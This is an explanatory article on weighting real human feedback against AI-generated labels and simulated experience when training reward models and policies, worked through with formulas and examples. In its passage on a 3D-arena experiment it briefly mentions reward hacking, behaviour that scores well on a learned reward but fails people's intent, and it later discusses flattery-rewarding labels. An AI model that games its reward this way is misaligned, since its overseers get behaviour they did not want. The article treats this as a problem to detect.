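# How much weight to give real human feedback and simulated experience when training AI on human values

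## What is being weighted: human judgements, model judgements and simulated behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common way of teaching an AI system what people value. A person reads a chatbot's two answers to the same question and picks the better one. After thousands of these judgements, training pushes the chatbot towards the kind of answer people chose. Human feedback is slow to collect and costs money, so developers also collect judgements from other AI models, reuse old data, and let the system practise inside a simulator. These sources differ in price and in the mistakes they contain, and a developer who uses more than one has to decide how much each should count.

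A *human label* is a comparison or rating made by a person and used as training data. A *model label* is the same kind of judgement made by an AI model. Suppose a team has 5,000 human comparisons and 500,000 model comparisons. The split is this uneven because model labels are much cheaper. In *Lecture 7*, part of a 2026 course on training language models, Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs $1 to $10 or more and a model comparison costs less than a cent. At those prices, the team's human labels cost $5,000 to $50,000 or more, and its model labels cost less than $5,000. If the team trains on all the labels and counts each one equally (*pooled training*), human labels make up about 1% of the data. If it discards the model labels, it has only 5,000 examples.

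The team can't look up the right balance of human and AI feedback. According to Lambert, no study has mapped the mix across all domains, and his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the balance in the latest models as unknown.

### From a label to a policy

In the standard pipeline the labels first train a *reward model*, which reads a question and an answer and returns one number for how good the answer is. The usual method comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that a judge's choice is a noisy reflection of it. In the form that Lambert derives, the probability that a judge prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

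$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_c$ the answer the judge chose and $y_r$ the answer the judge rejected. The reward model's score for an answer is $r_\theta(x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable parameters of the model, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of this loss:

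$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

If the two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer is 2 points ahead, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it is 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13 and the parameters get a large update. The formula has no term for who made the choice, so human and model labels count equally unless something else in the training set-up makes them count differently.

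The reward model then trains the *policy*, the part of the system that chooses actions or writes answers. A chatbot writes an answer piece by piece but gets a score only at the end, so many training methods add a *value function*, an estimate of the total future reward expected from a given situation. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the basic rule for learning one, the one-step temporal-difference update:

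$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,\big[\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,\big]$$

The situation at step $t$ is $s_t$ (for a chatbot, the question plus the text so far), and $V(s_t)$ is the current estimate of its value. The reward at that step is $r_t$, the next situation is $s_{t+1}$, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. The bracket is the gap between the value function's prediction and a new estimate based on one more step of experience. The *learning rate* $\eta$ sets how much of that gap is added to $V(s_t)$. Suppose $V(s_t)$ is 0.5, no reward arrives, the next situation has a value of 0.8, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\eta$ is 0.1. The gap is 0.3, and the estimate moves from 0.5 to 0.53. The policy learns to favour actions that turn out better than the value function predicted.

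Of these symbols, the reward $r_t$ and the next situation $s_{t+1}$ matter most for weighting. The reward comes from the judge through the reward model, and the next situation comes from whatever produced the behaviour, either the real world or a simulator. More human labels can correct errors in $r_t$ but not in $s_{t+1}$.

### Who produced the behaviour, and who judged it

The term "synthetic data" does not distinguish model judgements from simulated behaviour. Lambert defines it as any training data that another AI model helped generate, and notes that this is very broad. It covers both a model's judgement of a real conversation and a person's judgement of a simulated one, although the errors in the two have different causes.

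*Simulated experience* here means behaviour and its consequences generated by a learned model of the world or of a user. *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes the usual workflow, in which a model learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, then replaces the environment while the agent improves its policy on simulated sequences of events. *Replayed experience* is real data that is stored and reused in training.

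| | A person judges | A model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Real behaviour | A labeller picks the better of two answers the chatbot wrote. Replayed experience belongs here if it keeps its old human label. | An AI model picks the less harmful of two answers the chatbot wrote. Replayed experience belongs here if a reward model scores it. |
| Simulated behaviour | A contractor scores video clips that a learned simulator generated. | An agent imagines 128 possible futures and acts on the one its reward model scores highest. |

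A chatbot's own answers count as real behaviour, even though a machine wrote them, because they are what the team wants to judge. A simulated user's reply would belong in the bottom row.

Human and model judgements have been combined since AI feedback was first used. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) traces reinforcement learning from AI feedback to a 2022 system by Bai and colleagues, whose reward model learned harmlessness from model labels and helpfulness from human labels. The team with 5,000 and 500,000 labels has a harder problem than that division by topic, since both of its sources may cover the same questions and disagree.

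*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that covers both cells of the bottom row. The agent had to collect apples in a small 3D arena and, in one version, avoid falling off the edge. Twenty contractors explored the arena for 160 hours in total, and the researchers trained a simulator on the recordings. One contractor then spent ten hours watching 700 short clips from the simulator and drawing a curve for each to show how good the behaviour was from moment to moment. The last 200 clips were ones that the reward model scored very high or very low, which helps expose *reward hacking*, behaviour that scores well on the learned reward but fails to do what people wanted. The trained agent planned by simulating 128 random sequences of 100 steps, picking the one with the highest predicted reward, carrying out its first 50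 actions and planning again.

In the version with the cliff edge, this agent ate two of the three apples on average, and training it involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning. It learned from a programmed bonus for eating an apple as well as from the human curves. Judging how near a figure is to an apple is also very different from judging whether an answer is honest. The example still shows that simulated clips take little effort to produce once the simulator exists, but that building the simulator can take far more human time than the judging, in this case sixteen times as much.

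The same line of research shows how easily the two questions get mixed up. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) had introduced the method. In a navigation task, the reward model recognised every unsafe state and the agent never entered one, while agents trained with the comparison methods failed 75% of the time. But the "users" who labelled the behaviour were programs. The result is therefore evidence that a learned simulator can generate useful behaviour to ask about, but not evidence of how reliably people judge such behaviour. Only the later experiment with contractors tested that.

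Replayed experience belongs in the top row because the events really happened. Murphy describes a buffer of stored transitions (a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation), each of which can be used in many training updates. Replay's weakness is that the stored behaviour comes from earlier versions of the policy, which may have acted quite differently from the current one.

### Effective weight

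The *effective weight* of a source is its share of the total pull on the learned parameters, however that share comes about. A team can set it by four means: the loss weight (a number that multiplies the loss on each example), the *sampling share* (the fraction of each training batch that comes from the source), the learning rate, and the number of repeated updates on each example. To a first approximation the four multiply together:

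$$E_k = \frac{w_k\, p_k\, \eta_k\, m_k\, g_k}{\sum_j w_j\, p_j\, \eta_j\, m_j\, g_j}$$

$E_k$ is the effective weight of source $k$, and the sum in the denominator runs over all sources $j$. For each source, $w$ is the loss weight, $p$ the sampling share, $\eta$ the learning rate and $m$ the number of updates made on an example each time it comes up. The last factor, $g$, is the average strength with which one example pulls on the parameters before any of these settings apply. (This treats pulls as if they simply added up. In practice contradictory labels partly cancel.)

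If the team pools all the labels and gives each one equal pull, the 5,000 human labels have an effective weight of about 1%. Multiplying the loss on each human label by 100 raises this to 50%. Filling half of every batch with human labels also gives 50%, but the training can be very different, because the team then uses each human label 100 times in one pass through its 500,000 model labels. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to train a reward model for a single pass over the data, to avoid overfitting.

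Effective weights can also arise without anyone choosing them. Lambert gives the example of InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model whose labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each question. Four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36, so a question with nine answers would have counted six times as much as a question with four, simply because of how the data was structured. OpenAI divided the loss for each question by its number of pairs, which is a loss weight in the sense used here.

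The team can't set the factor $g$ directly, and it changes during training. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, an example's pull is proportional to one minus the probability the reward model gives to the recorded choice. The pull is 0.12 if the reward model scores the recorded choice 2 points above the alternative, and 0.88 if the score is 2 points below. If the reward model comes to agree with nearly all the model labels, each of them pulls less, and the balance shifts towards the human labels without any change by the team.

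### Human labels against an oracle

The modern form of this pipeline goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which also measured how useful human labels were. The researchers trained policies on eight simulated robotics tasks and tested them in the same hand-written physics simulator, so for these tasks the simulator serves as the real world. Contractors compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and usually took three to five seconds to say which was better. They made 700 comparisons for each task.

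For comparison, the researchers replaced the person with an oracle, a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. They ran it with 350, 700 and 1,400 comparisons. With 700, the policies nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning that had direct access to the true reward, and with 1,400 they did slightly better. Depending on the task, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient.

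These ratios are rough because the human results come from a single run per task, while the oracle results average five runs, and because one of the researchers labelled two of the tasks, Reacher and Cheetah. The pattern was similar on a set of Atari games, where human labels usually did as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer oracle labels.

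On the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, human labels clearly beat the oracle's. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guided learning better than the programmed reward's bonus for staying upright. Human labels also did better in Enduro, a racing game, where people tended to reward any progress towards passing another car. In both tasks, people supplied information that the programmed reward lacked or captured poorly, and the resulting policies scored higher even on that programmed reward.

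The range from one half to one does not carry over to the chatbot team, because "synthetic" in this experiment meant labels computed from the true reward, the same quantity that later graded the policy, and no one has a true reward for human values. Programs can check some properties of an answer. Lambert describes preference pairs built from whether a mathematical answer is correct, or whether every sentence of a poem starts with the required letter. But no program returns the correct score for tact or fairness. The chatbot team is trying to learn human judgement itself, so its 500,000 model labels are imperfect copies of that judgement, whereas in 2017 the human labels were noisy copies of synthetic labels that were correct by definition.

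Researchers still use oracles of this kind because they cost little and make experiments easy to repeat. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six types of feedback, including ratings, comparisons and corrections, across ten control environments. They derived all of it from known rewards and added noise to imitate human error. This noise tends to average out as labels accumulate. A language model's labels can also carry *bias*, systematic error that more data from the same source does not reduce. Lambert reports a rule of thumb from early debates about AI feedback, that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels have little noise but a lot of bias. The rule is an intuition rather than a measurement, but if it is even roughly right, the 500,000 model labels could agree almost perfectly and still be wrong in the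 same direction.

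## Calculating the weight from the noise and bias of each source

The best weight for a source depends on how noisy and how biased its labels are, and in a simple enough case a short calculation gives the answer. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024) do this for estimating an average in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*. They use "surrogate data" to mean any cheaper substitute for real data.

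Suppose a team wants to estimate how helpful people find a certain kind of answer on average. It has $n$ human scores, which scatter around the true average with a standard deviation of 1. It also has $m$ scores from an AI model, which have the same standard deviation, but their center is too high or too low by a fixed bias. Let $B$ be the square of that bias. The team combines the two sources by giving weight $a$ to the average model score and $1-a$, the effective weight of the human labels, to the average human score.

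The estimate goes wrong in two ways. The bias shifts it by $a$ times the bias, which adds $a^2B$ to the expected squared error. The scatter adds $1/n$ for the human average and $1/m$ for the model average, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

$$\text{error}(a) = a^2 B + \frac{a^2}{m} + \frac{(1-a)^2}{n}$$

Raising $a$ increases the first two terms and shrinks the third. The error is lowest where its slope is zero, at $a(B + 1/m) = (1-a)/n$, which gives

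$$a^* = \frac{1/n}{B + 1/m + 1/n}$$

With 100 human labels, 10,000 model labels and a bias of 0.2 (a fifth of the scatter in one person's scores), $B$ is 0.04 and $a^*$ is 0.01/0.0501, or about 0.20. The human labels get about 80% of the weight, although they are only about 1% of the data. The second column of the table repeats the calculation with a bias of 0.02.

| 100 human and 10,000 model labels | Bias 0.2 | Bias 0.02 |
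|---|---|---|
| Best weight on the human labels | 80% | 4.8% |
| Model labels that one human label outweighs | 401 | 5 |
| Error with the best weight | 0.0080 | 0.00048 |
| Error with human labels alone | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Error with pooled training | 0.0393 | 0.00049 |

With the larger bias, pooled training is about four times worse than discarding the model labels, but it is almost as good as the best weighting when the bias is the smaller one.

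The second row comes from dividing each source's weight by its number of labels. The human weight per label is proportional to $(B + 1/m)/n$ and the model weight per label to $(1/n)/m$. The $n$ cancels, and one human label counts

$$1 + mB$$

times as much as one model label. More human labels raise the total human weight but leave this ratio alone. More model labels raise the ratio, because each new one repeats the same bias.

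Equivalently, and more intuitively, the model labels together are worth $1/(B + 1/m)$ human labels. In the first example they are worth 25, so the best weighting of human to model labels is 100 to 25. However many model labels there are, they are worth at most $1/B$ human labels, which is also 25 in this example. With a bias of 0.02, the limit is 2,500, and 10,000 model labels are worth 2,000.

If the chatbot team's comparisons behaved like these scores, then at a bias of 0.2 its 500,000 model labels would be worth the same 25 human labels, and its 5,000 human labels should get 99.5% of the weight. At a bias of 0.02, the model labels would be worth about 2,490 human labels, and the human share would fall to 67%. Making the model labels less noisy would hardly change the weights. In the first example, removing all the noise would only lower the ratio from 401 to 400.

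### Choosing the weight when the bias is unknown

The formula uses the bias, which the team doesn't know. The team could estimate it by comparing the two averages, but an average of 100 human labels is typically off by 0.1. A gap of 0.1 between the averages could come from a bias of 0.02, a bias of 0.2 or no bias.

Underestimating the bias of the model labels does more harm than overestimating it. If the team assumes a bias of 0.02 when it is really 0.2, the error is 0.036, more than three times the error from human labels alone. If it assumes 0.2 when the bias is really 0.02, the error is 0.0064, which loses most of the benefit of the model labels but is still lower than the error without them. The error is a parabola in $a$, so any weight on the model labels below $2a^*$ is better than none. A team that is unsure of the bias should therefore give more weight to the human labels.

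Strangely, $a^*$ is never zero. However bad the model labels are, giving them a little weight reduces the expected error. Jain and colleagues trace this to Stein's paradox, a classic result in statistics. Someone estimating several averages at once can lower the total squared error by pulling all the estimates towards an arbitrary point by the right amount. Here that point is the average model score. The pull adds a little bias but removes more variance. With three or more quantities, a suitable amount can be estimated from the data, but with a single quantity someone has to know $B$. The gain can also be tiny. At a bias of 10, the best weight on the model labels is 0.01%.

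For models that learn more than an average, Jain and colleagues propose a scaling law, a formula for how error changes with the amount of data:

$$R(a) - R_* \approx a^2 S_\infty + \Big[a^2 (S_m - S_\infty)^{1/\beta} + (1-a)^2 H_n^{1/\beta}\Big]^{\beta}$$

$R(a)$ is the error on real test data, and $R_*$ is the lowest error any model could reach. $H_n$ is the excess over that minimum after training on $n$ real examples alone, and $S_m$ is the excess after training on $m$ surrogate examples alone. $S_\infty$ is the excess that would remain with unlimited surrogate data, so it corresponds to $B$. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly error falls as data is added. When $\beta = 1$, the law becomes the formula for the average. To use the law, a team trains some models on real data only and some on surrogate data only, fits a curve to each set of results, and calculates the best $a$ for any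 mixture.

The simpler method is to train with several values of $a$ and keep the one that does best on held-out human labels. This doesn't require an estimate of the bias, but it uses up human labels. If a reward model agrees with people on 70% of comparisons, a test on 1,000 held-out comparisons measures that rate to within about 3 percentage points. That is precise enough to rule out a bad weight but not to find the exact best one. An approximate weight is usually good enough, because the error curve is flat near its minimum.

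Jain and colleagues tested the approach by training classifiers to tell positive IMDB film reviews from negative ones, with film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes or book reviews from Goodreads as the surrogate data. A well-chosen weight gave lower error than either source alone, and the error at the best weight kept falling as they added data of either kind. When every review counted equally, adding surrogate reviews could make the classifier worse.

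In the curves they fitted for logistic regression, one type of classifier, the error levels off at about 0.10 with unlimited IMDB reviews, 0.20 with unlimited Goodreads reviews alone, and 0.25 with unlimited Rotten Tomatoes reviews alone. Book reviews were therefore a better stand-in for IMDB's film reviews than film reviews from another site. These limits are extrapolations, but they suggest that a team shouldn't set weights by how similar two sources look.

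None of the reviews had AI labels, so an image experiment in the same paper is closer to the chatbot team's problem. The researchers trained a neural network on 10,000 of the real images, then had it label 50,000 pictures from a different collection. The scaling law did well at predicting the results of mixing the two sets. But those 10,000 images were also part of the real training data, so the network's labels carried over some information from the human labels.

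### An older bound, and when it says to ignore the cheap source

Researchers in domain adaptation, the study of training on one kind of data for use on another, had worked on the same weighted combination much earlier. *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, from 2007, gave limits on the error of a classifier trained on a large inaccurate source and a small accurate one. It also showed cases where unequal weights do much better than pooled training. A fuller version of the theory followed in 2010. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the part of its bound that depends on the weight is

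$$2\sqrt{k\left(\frac{(1-a)^2}{n} + \frac{a^2}{m}\right)} + 2aD$$

The expression under the root contains the same two noise terms as before, multiplied by $k$, which measures the classifier's flexibility. $D$ measures the total difference between the sources. The bound holds for any classifier of limited flexibility, so it doesn't depend on the normally distributed noise assumed in the averaging example.

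It also divides the difference $D$ into parts. One part is the difference between the inputs, such as the kinds of question each source covers. A team can estimate this without labels by training a classifier to tell which source an item came from. Another part is the lowest combined error that a single classifier could achieve on both sources. If people and an AI model judge the same comparisons and disagree on 20% of them, no reward model can match both, and this part is at least 0.2. Measuring this part requires human labels. When the two sources cover the same questions, it is nearly all of $D$.

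Minimizing the bound leads to pooled training when $D$ is zero, as the averaging formula does when $B$ is zero. The two methods give different weights when human labels are plentiful. Once $n$ reaches $k/D^2$, the bound is lowest at $a = 0$, which means ignoring the simulated data however much there is, whereas the averaging formula never gives it zero weight. For a simple linear classifier with $k$ = 1,601 and $D$ = 0.715, the threshold is about 3,130 labels.

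The formulas conflict because they count bias differently. The bound adds $2aD$, which grows in proportion to $a$, while the squared error adds $a^2B$, which is negligible when the biased source's weight $a$ is small. The bound is also a worst-case guarantee, and the weight that minimises a guarantee need not minimise the actual error. Jain and colleagues similarly criticise bounds of this kind for not showing the full advantage of weighting. For a reward model with billions of parameters, $k$ would far exceed the number of labels, and the bound would be too loose to rule out almost any level of error. It remains useful to the chatbot team because it separates differences in the questions from differences in the judgements.

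### Correcting the model labels instead of outvoting them

So far the human labels have competed with the model labels for weight. They can also measure the model's error, so that the team can subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this into a general method, building on older techniques from survey sampling. The AI model judges a large set of $m$ items and also the $n$ items that people judged. The corrected average is

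$$\hat{\mu} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f(\tilde{x}_i)}_{\text{model's average}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)}_{\text{model's average error}}$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's label for an item and $y$ is the human label.

For example, suppose an AI model labels 70% of 10,000 answers as tactful. People label 100 other answers, chosen at random, and find 60 tactful. The model labels 72 of the same 100 as tactful. It accepts 15 that people rejected and rejects 3 that people accepted, so it overestimates the share of tactful answers by 12 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 70% minus 12 points, or 58%.

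The correction also reduces the uncertainty. The human labels alone give 60%, plus or minus 9.6 points at the 95% confidence level. The corrected estimate has a margin of 8.0 points, which would take about 143 human labels to match, so the correction adds the equivalent of about 43 human labels. Averaging in model labels with a 12-point bias adds the equivalent of only about 17, by the earlier formula adjusted for the smaller scatter of yes-or-no labels. Correction gains more because it uses the agreement between the model and people on individual answers, which an average ignores.

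If the model's labels barely track the human ones, subtracting their error adds more noise than it removes. *PPI++* (2023) therefore introduced a setting $\lambda$ that controls how much of the correction to use:

$$\hat{\mu}_\lambda = \text{human average} + \lambda\,\big(\text{model's average on the large set} - \text{model's average on the human-labelled set}\big)$$

The estimate is the human average when $\lambda = 0$ and the full correction when $\lambda = 1$. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the model is biased. In the tact example, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.68, which gives 59% with a margin of 7.5 points. According to *PPI++*, choosing $\lambda$ this way is essentially never worse than setting it to 0 or 1.

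The basic method assumes that both sets of items come from the same population. If the team sends people only the answers it finds hardest, it measures the model's error on hard answers and then subtracts that error from the results for all answers. Choosing each new item based on earlier judgements also breaks the standard assumptions, though *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes extensions that allow it.

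The same subtraction works on a training loss. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply it to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They compute the loss on the AI-labelled comparisons, then subtract the average amount by which using AI labels instead of human ones changes the loss on the human-labelled comparisons. They also reweight the human-labelled pairs if these came from a different mix of answers than the AI-labelled pairs. The part of their error bound that comes from the human-labelled data depends on the rate of disagreement divided by $n$, the number of human labels. If people and the AI disagree on 10% of comparisons, that part is as small as it would be with ten times as many human labels and no AI labels.

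In one of their tests, a small language model learned to write positive film reviews. The researchers flipped 40% of the preference labels at random to imitate a faulty AI judge, then restored the correct label on 20% of the pairs. The corrected method beat the starting model in 93.3% of comparisons, compared with 83.9% for pooled training and 96.1% for training on entirely correct labels. The "human" labels in this test came from GPT-4o-mini. Random flips affect every kind of answer equally, whereas a real AI judge might favour long answers. The experiment therefore shows that the subtraction works on uniform errors, which are the easiest to remove. *DeDPO* (2026) applies a similar correction to image generators and reports that it matched or exceeded training on fully human-labelled data.

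### Combining weighting and correction

A pure correction estimates the model's error from $n$ human labels, and adding more model labels doesn't remove the noise in that estimate. If the model's bias is tiny, the correction can add more error than it removes.

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, deal with this by mixing the corrected estimate with the raw model labels. With unlimited model labels, the best weight on the corrected estimate is

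$$\frac{B}{B + S/n}$$

where $S$ is the part of the variation in human labels that the model's labels don't predict. In the tact example $B$ is 0.0144 and $S/n$ is about 0.0015, so the corrected estimate gets 91% of the weight. If the model were too generous by only 2 points, and otherwise tracked people equally well, the figure would be 22%. If the model's labels predicted nothing about individual human labels, $S$ would equal the full human noise, and the formula would become the one from Jain and colleagues with $m$ set to infinity. Outvoting is thus a special case, and the better the model tracks people item by item, the less human labelling the team needs.

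During training, Frankel and colleagues apply this mix to the gradients (the adjustments computed from each batch of data) and keep retuning it, since the effect of the bias changes as the model learns. They compared their automatic mixture with many fixed ones at two levels of artificial bias. Their method came close to using only the AI labels when those were accurate, and settled on a mixture when they were biased. In larger tests, on a language model with about 3 billion parameters, they report better results than earlier methods that only correct for bias.

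### Deciding which human labels to buy

All these formulas take the number of human labels as given. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) ask how to spend a fixed budget on two kinds of human judgement. A person can either give an item a full score or say which of two AI models' scores is closer to the truth. The second kind, which they call a preference, is cheaper. It differs from the chatbot team's comparisons, in which people choose between answers, not scores. The AI scores count as free. The paper's method, Preference-Calibrated Active Learning, uses a first batch of fully scored items to decide which kind of judgement to collect for each new item, then combines the new judgements with the AI scores in one corrected estimate. That estimate leaves out the first batch, which wastes some information.

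Under these assumptions, the estimate needs some full scores, because its variance grows without limit as their share approaches zero. If both AI models are too generous, for example, a person can say which score is closer, but that doesn't reveal how far off both are.

Preferences are worth buying when they cost little for the information they add. The simplest version, which doesn't choose between individual items, compares how many times more a full score costs than a preference with how many times more information it adds. If a full score costs ten times as much but adds only five times as much information, the best plan includes some preferences.

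Dong and colleagues tested the method by estimating how politeness relates to hedging phrases such as "I think" in 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness. GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model provided the free scores. When a full score cost 100 times as much as a preference, the method gave clearly narrower margins of error than spending the whole budget on full scores, and the margins still contained the right answer about as often as they should. They computed the preferences from the existing human ratings instead of asking anyone, so the preferences didn't include the mistakes that real people would make. The experiment also estimated a statistic and did not train a policy.

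### Where a single figure for bias fails

The averaging formula assumes that the same bias applies everywhere. Suppose the model's scores are 0.2 too high for medical questions and 0.2 too low for questions about relationships, with half the labels on each topic. The average bias is zero, so the formula leads to pooled training, and a single overall correction would change nothing. Within each topic, however, the pooled error is 0.039, about twice the 0.020 from using only that topic's 50 human labels. Doing the calculation separately for each topic puts 67% of the weight on the human labels and cuts the error to 0.013, but the team then has to estimate each topic's bias from 50 human labels instead of 100. Some methods learn a weight for every example, which makes the shortage of labels worse.

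Rare topics are the hardest case. *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2025) criticises models that treat real and synthetic data as two bell curves with different centres. Text generators tend to leave out uncommon material altogether. In the paper's analysis, a model learns the common material quickly, then hits a plateau, and improves again only when it has seen enough rare examples from the real data. If real data makes up 1% of the mix, the plateau ends when the model has seen roughly 100 times as much data as it had when the plateau began. The argument concerns synthetic text, not labels, and assumes a sharp cut-off between common and rare material. Even so, changing the weight on synthetic data cannot make up for material missing from it.

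The formulas also assume that human labels are right on average. Human labels that reward flattery are a well-known exception. Suppose the model's scores are correct and the human scores are 0.2 too high, perhaps because the labellers were hurried. The gap between the sources is the same as in the first example, so the team attributes it to the model and gives 80% of the weight to the biased human labels. The resulting error is 0.032, compared with 0.0001 for the model labels alone. Neither held-out labels from the same people nor prediction-powered inference can reveal the mistake, because both methods treat the human label as the truth.

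Errors that both sources share are harder still to notice. AI judges often learn from human preference data, so they can pick up its faults. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on pairs of answers built to differ in superficial features such as length. The models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of the evaluations, and the researchers traced the biases to patterns in the training data. Human judgments revealed these biases because the pairs were designed to expose them, and ordinary labels might not have revealed them.

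Suppose the human labels are 0.3 too high and the model labels 0.5 too high. The gap is again 0.2, so the formula again gives 80% human weight and a predicted error of 0.008. The true error is about 0.12, fifteen times as large. If both sources were 0.3 too high, the gap would be zero and the result would be pooled training.

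## Applying the weight through the loss, sampling, learning rate or repeated updates

Suppose the chatbot team decides that its 5,000 human labels should pull as strongly on the parameters, in total, as its 500,000 model labels. It can get there by any of the four means in the formula for effective weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training rule, picks an example at random and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on it:

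$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, w\, \nabla \ell(\theta)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on the example, $w$ is its loss weight and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The gradient $\nabla \ell$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest and how steeply it rises. Multiplying $w$ by 100 changes the step exactly as much as multiplying $\eta$ by 100. Picking each human label 100 times as often as each model label, or taking 100 steps each time a human label comes up, gives the same average balance between human and model labels as long as the steps are small.

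| Means | Setting that gives human labels half the pull | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Loss weight | Multiply the loss on each human label by 100 | Rare, very large steps |
| Learning rate | Use a rate 100 times higher for human labels | The same large steps under SGD |
| Sampling share | Fill half of every batch with human labels | The model memorises the labels it sees over and over |
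| Repeated updates | Take 100 steps in a row on each human label | The model lurches towards whichever label came last, and may memorise it |

### Rare large steps or frequent small ones

An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, compared the noise from loss weights with the noise from changing the sampling share. If a source makes up a fraction $f$ of the data and should have a fraction $a$ of the influence on the update, it adds $a^2/f$ times its squared gradient to the noise under a loss weight, but only $a$ times under resampling. For the team's human labels, $a$ is 0.5 and $f$ is about 0.01, so the multipliers are 25 and 0.5. If the two sources' gradients are equal in size and opposite in direction, the variance of a one-example update is about 25 times higher with the loss weight. Bigger batches reduce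 the noise of both methods, but with the loss weight, a batch of 100 randomly picked labels still has a 37% chance of containing no human label.

Large steps can also make training unstable. An and colleagues built an example with one parameter and two valleys in the loss, a shallow one at −1 and a deeper one at 1. The examples that favour the deeper valley make up 10% of the data but should have 60% of the influence, so each needs a loss weight of 6. With a learning rate of 0.5, an update on one of these examples moves the parameter three times its distance from the valley floor, leaving it twice as far away on the other side. Starting from 1.1, five such updates in a row take the parameter to −2.2, in the shallow valley. Resampling avoids this because each step covers only half the distance to the floor. Under the paper's stability conditions, training stays near the deeper valley at learning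 rates up to 2 with resampling, but only up to 0.33 with loss weights.

Resampling repeats examples, which the model can then overfit. In *Upsample or Upweight?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared oversampling with loss weights by training a translation model on 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian pairs, close to the team's ratio of 100 to 1. In theory the two methods have the same average gradient, but in practice the sizes of the gradients varied less from batch to batch with oversampling (a variance of 0.62, against 2.25 with loss weights). The model also learned faster with oversampling. But when the researchers paired Romanian with French and heavily oversampled the Romanian data, the model began to overfit that data before it had finished learning French. With enough training, both methods reached the same loss on held-out data.

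The team can combine resampling with loss weighting. If human labels fill 10% of each batch and have a loss weight of 9, they still have half the pull. Each human label then comes up about 11 times in one pass through the model labels, compared with 100 times under resampling alone. In the example of opposing pulls, the variance is 2.8 times that of pure resampling, compared with 25 times under loss weighting alone.

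Repeating an update on one label many times in a row moves a value less than multiplying the loss by the same number, because each step shrinks the gap that the next one acts on. At a learning rate of 0.01, 100 updates move the value 63% of the way to the label, whereas one update with a loss weight of 100 moves it the whole way. For the same reason, repeated steps at a low rate don't overshoot the label.

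### Two learning rates for one value

The cost of a high learning rate is easiest to see in the value function's update rule, reduced to a single situation with no future reward. A fraction $p$ of the updates use human rewards, which average $r_H$, and the rest use simulated rewards, which average $r_S$. The learning rate is $h$ for human rewards and $s$ for simulated ones. The average change per update is

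$$p\,h\,(r_H - V) + (1-p)\,s\,(r_S - V)$$

The estimate stops drifting when this is zero, which happens at

$$V^* = \frac{p\,h\,r_H + (1-p)\,s\,r_S}{p\,h + (1-p)\,s}$$

The resting point is therefore the average of the two rewards, weighted by $ph$ and $(1-p)s$. If 5% of updates are human and the learning rates are equal, human judgement gets 5% of the weight. Simulated updates are then 19 times as common, so a human rate 19 times the simulated rate gives human judgement half the weight, and a rate 76 times the simulated rate gives it 80%.

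| Human share of updates | $h$ | $s$ | Human share of the say | Typical wobble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5% | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.01 | 50% | 0.23 |
| 5% | 0.76 | 0.01 | 80% | 0.66 |
| 80% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 80% | 0.07 |

The last column is the standard deviation of the estimate once it has settled, assuming individual rewards from both sources have the same average and a standard deviation of 1. If the averages differ, the estimate also moves back and forth between them.

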